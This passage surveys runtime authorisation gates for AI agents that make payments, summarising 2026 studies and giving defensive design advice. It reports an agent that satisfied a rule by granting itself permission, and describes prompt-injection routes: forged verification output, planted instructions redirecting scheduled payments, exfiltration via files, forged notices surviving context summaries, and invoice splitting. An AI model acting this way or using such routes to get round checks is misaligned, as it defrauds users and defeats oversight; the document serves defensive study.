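*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for action gates. Each agent has a signed passport that lists what it may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. A hook sends every tool call to a policy service, which compares the call with the passport and returns a signed decision. If the service does not respond, the hook refuses the call.

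Uchibeke tested the design in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed any recipient and large amounts, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded. The median decision took 53 ms, excluding network time.

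The gap between 74.6% and zero does not show how well the gate recognises fraud. The passport on the hardest level granted no payment capability, so the service had to refuse every transfer and would have refused a company's legitimate payments to suppliers too. aiAuthZ similarly blocked every dangerous call by reserving the tools for owners. Contestants also chose their own level, so the two groups of attackers may have differed in skill and persistence. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system and ran the contest.

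The follow-up was better controlled. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models from 8 laboratories. In one condition the model's transfers went straight to a simulated bank, and in the other a policy check came first. The models, prompts and settings were otherwise the same. The most useful results come from the three middle levels, where the policy allowed payments to one or three named recipients and to nobody else:

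| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Some runs were missing from one condition or the other. Among the 68,970 pairs with the same model, prompt and type of replay, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. The check refused only 187 of 25,640 transfer calls, 148 of them because of the recipient, so it did not get this result by blocking everything.

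The true failure rate could still be above zero. Runs that replay the same contest session are not independent, so Uchibeke bases the estimate on the 790 sessions rather than on individual runs. If each session had a probability p of producing a forbidden payment, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^790. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/790, or 0.38%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Most of the 140 failures occurred because attackers typed text that imitated the output of the tool for verifying recipients. Seven of the models acted as if the verification had already happened. When Uchibeke replayed these conversations in full, they produced 111 forbidden payments without the policy check and none with it, because the policy check compared the actual recipient with the list and ignored the conversation.

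The study used one transfer tool and no legitimate tasks, so it can't show how often the check would block legitimate payments. Uchibeke was again testing his own company's product, though he released the data and scoring code.

### Routes the gate does not cover

A gate might check every call to the tool that pays invoices but not calls to the tool that edits scheduled payments. A misled agent could then change the account on next month's rent, and the attacker would receive the money without the agent calling the payment tool. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, one planted instruction told the agent to redirect a scheduled payment in this way. Their rule for transfers did not cover the editing tool, but a broader rule against changes the user had not requested did.

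In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) report three enforcement gaps in their own system. It was meant to keep sensitive records out of certain locations, but the tools for creating, copying and summarising records could each put one there without triggering the check. An audit exposed one gap, a test that reordered the steps exposed another, and an agent stumbled on the third by itself. The rules had been correct throughout. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that complete enforcement depends on covering every tool, which work on the rules cannot guarantee.

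The proposed remedy is a coverage test, which attempts a forbidden action with each tool that can produce a restricted effect and passes only if every attempt is refused. The invoice company could list every tool that moves money or changes where it goes, including those for refunds, payroll and supplier records, and try each one with a forbidden account in a test copy of the system.

The test covers only the tools on the list, and a software update can add a new tool. The company should rerun the test after each update and have the gate refuse unknown tools. If the bank requires a token for every payment, it will also block payments through routes that nobody listed, but only from accounts at that bank.

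### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

If the company requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000, an attacker can split a $20,000 bill into five invoices of $4,000. A gate that checks each payment separately will allow all five. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness in the Open Agent Passport and plans to add running totals.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares a checker that remembers earlier requests with one that doesn't. Each received 500 consecutive requests that were all acceptable on their own. The checker without memory necessarily approved all 500, while the one with memory approved two.

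A rolling budget is a simple form of memory. The gate allows a payment only if:

amount spent in the past 24 hours + new payment ≤ daily limit

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a budget of this kind and warns that the total can change between the check and the payment. With a limit of $10,000 and $7,000 already spent, two payments of $2,000 might arrive at the same moment. Each check reads $7,000 and calculates a new total of $9,000, so both payments pass and the company spends $11,000. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the money in the same database transaction as the check.

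Some forbidden results depend on where data came from rather than on totals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows the problem.

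The paper's monitor tracks that history by treating each file the agent writes as if it may contain anything the agent read to make it. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden steps. When it also blocked actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out a violation fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Rules can also require an agent to act in a particular order. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The rule requires the agent to list last week's transactions first, then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

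Remembering earlier steps can also reduce false refusals. In a test by Kekatos and colleagues, a checker without memory missed six of nine attacks and refused three of nine legitimate sequences, partly because it had no record of permission already given. Their full monitor made no mistakes at its strictest setting, but they had designed the attacks around their own rules. A real attacker can stay below the daily budget or find a sequence that no rule covers.

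### A misled agent acting within its user's authority

A dishonest courier might bill the company twice for one $1,200 delivery under two invoice numbers. The courier is an approved supplier, the account is correct, the amount is within the limit, and nobody has paid the second invoice. The agent has the authority to pay it, so the gate allows the payment.

The diverted payments that got past Yu and colleagues' gate were of this kind. The gate refused all 183 calls that would have helped the attacker directly, but it could confirm only that the user had asked for a change, not which change.

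The payments that passed the check in Uchibeke's second study raise the same doubt, because each began with a contestant's attack. At one level of the contest, 809 of the 1,293 attack prompts led all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. Uchibeke does not count these payments as successful attacks, because the policy allowed them. He does not call them legitimate either, because nobody judged whether the person asking was entitled to the money.

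The gate or the independent signer can catch the courier's second invoice by comparing each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record, then marking that delivery as paid. An employee colluding with the courier could still record a false delivery. Some services, such as legal advice, leave no delivery record, so a person has to confirm the work.

### A wrong policy

A gate enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a correct one. Before a new version of the policy takes effect, the company can run it on last month's payments and some invented bad ones, and examine every decision that changes. The examples should go beyond those a designer would choose by hand. Kekatos and colleagues generated hundreds of random variations and found that two tools looked up the same permission under different names, so the monitor had refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type. Replaying old payments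 still can't show how a policy will handle a situation that has never come up.

#### Policies generated from a summary

Some gates have a language model write a new policy for each request, listing the actions needed to carry it out. This depends on knowing what the user asked for, which becomes harder in long conversations. When a conversation becomes too long for the agent's model to read, the agent's software replaces the older messages with a summary written by a model.

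*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 cases in which Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaced earlier conversation with a summary. Each time, the software inserted the summary as though the user had written it. A policy generator that reads the latest user message would therefore treat the summary as the user's own words, including anything it repeats from an attacker's document.

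In one test, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which contains no instructions but lists a different account for the rent. After the software summarises the conversation, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model wrote the policies, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act under the faulty policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

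A better summary can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the chance that the policy allows the account in a genuine notice, and p_A the chance that it allows the account in a forged one. For any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it, Fei and colleagues prove that:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how much genuine and forged notices differ statistically, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system must accept forged notices as often as genuine ones.

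One solution is to record who wrote each message. The software attaches an authentication code to every user message when it arrives, and the policy generator receives only those messages, complete and in order. If one is missing or altered, the policy allows nothing. The agent still reads the summary. With this protection, no attack succeeded in 40 attacked sessions, and the agent finished at least as many of the user's tasks as without it.

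The protection doesn't cover details that the user leaves to a document. If the user says "pay the account on the notice" and the notice is forged, the money still goes to the account it lists, unless someone has authenticated the notice's source. The authentication keys also have to stay where the agent can't reach them.

A company could instead fix the policy at the start of the conversation, before the agent reads any documents. But in tests with two requests per session, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 when it got a new policy for each request.

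### Approval without reading

The company can ask a person to decide on payments that the rules can't settle. But a finance manager who has approved 40 ordinary payments in a day may approve a fraudulent one without looking at it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test reported by the vendor blog Hyrax, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Hyrax's account is secondhand, and Anthropic published its own data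 while arguing for automatic review.

Smaller studies found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do; some reports fell into both groups. Yet *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents still rely heavily on asking users.

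A more informative prompt can help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
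| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests were unsafe and they made only 12 decisions. A finance manager who rarely sees fraud would probably be less alert. The company should keep approval requests rare, for example by asking only about payments without a matching purchase order, and state the full effect of each one.

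### Attacks on the outside services

Moving the signing key and the log out of the gate gives attackers a reason to go after the systems that hold them.

| Target | What an attacker gains | Control | What the control leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Valid tokens for any payment | The bank requires signatures from two signers on different systems | Flaws that both signers share, and more outages |
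| Log keeper | A chance to delete or change entries | Outside checkpoints and a second copy of the entries | Changes made since the last checkpoint or copy |
| Purchase-order system | A genuine-looking order for a false invoice | One employee creates each order and another approves it | Collusion, or two stolen logins |

These controls do little if one person administers the gate, the signer and the log server. That person, or anyone who steals their login, can reset passwords on all three, approve a payment and then remove the evidence. Hosting all three in one cloud account creates the same risk, even on separate machines.

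The hosted version of the Open Agent Passport concentrates authority in a similar way. A single service looks up the agent's passport, applies the policy and signs the decision. An attacker who controlled it could probably sign approvals for actions the policy forbids. Uchibeke's guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the signing keys.

The invoice company can put the signer and the log in different cloud accounts, with separate administrators and password recovery methods. But if both administrators sign in through the same company login system, an attacker who controls that system can reach both accounts. A small company with only one administrator could pay an outside firm to run the log.

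#### Protecting policy updates

An attacker who can edit the policy or the approved supplier list doesn't need to break into the gate. Kekatos and colleagues found a version of this problem in their system. The agent could call the tool that granted permission to release records, so it satisfied the rule by giving itself permission. They changed the system to record who granted each permission and to ignore any that came from the agent.

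The company can require two people to sign every policy change, using devices that neither the agent nor the gate can reach. The gate and the signer should also reject policies with older version numbers, so that an attacker can't restore a looser one. Changes that loosen the rules could take effect a day later, after a notice to the finance team, while changes that tighten them apply at once.

Changes to settings that switch off protection need the same two approvals and one-day delay. The Open Agent Passport, for example, lets operators make the gate fail open during development or migration, and an attacker could use that setting. An emergency override should require the two approvals but not the delay. Two people can still approve a bad change if they both believe the same false explanation. The delay also means the company can't pay a new supplier on the day it signs a contract.

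### Recovery after a compromise

Suppose an auditor finds on Thursday that a $9,500 payment went to an unknown account on Tuesday, and the evidence suggests that the gate was compromised. The order of the company's response matters, because new credentials are useless if the attacker still controls the machine that receives them.

1. Revoke access. The company cancels the gate's login to the signer and every other credential it held. If the attacker may have reached the signer, the bank must also stop accepting its key. This comes before any investigation because, under the signing limits in the earlier example, every hour of delay could cost $100,000. Staff should disconnect the gate without wiping it, so that investigators can copy its memory and disk.
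2. Establish when the compromise began, using records that the attacker could not change, such as the bank's statement and the log's outside checkpoints. Tuesday's payment shows only that the attacker was active by then. If staff last rebuilt the gate from verified code on Monday at 08:00, and nothing suggests an earlier break-in, the company should distrust everything the gate did after that.
3. Re-examine every approval since Monday at 08:00. Staff compare each one with its purchase order and with a copy of the supplier records from before that time. They also look for changes to scheduled payments, supplier accounts and policies, and ask the bank to recall any fraudulent payments. A payment with too little evidence stays on the list of open questions. A single missed item can matter more than all the others, as the Google certificate did at DigiNotar.
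4. Rebuild the gate on a clean machine, from reviewed code, after fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. A backup from Wednesday might contain the attacker's program. If staff also have to restore the signer, they should use the bank statement to bring its list of paid invoices up to date.
5. Issue new credentials to the rebuilt gate, and check that the old ones no longer work. The company can then run the coverage test and a few small payments before it lets the agent resume.

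This procedure won't recover money that the bank can't recall. The estimated start may also be too late if the attacker broke in before Monday and the rebuild left the flaw in place. Starting the review a month earlier would reduce that risk, but staff would have to check many more payments by hand.
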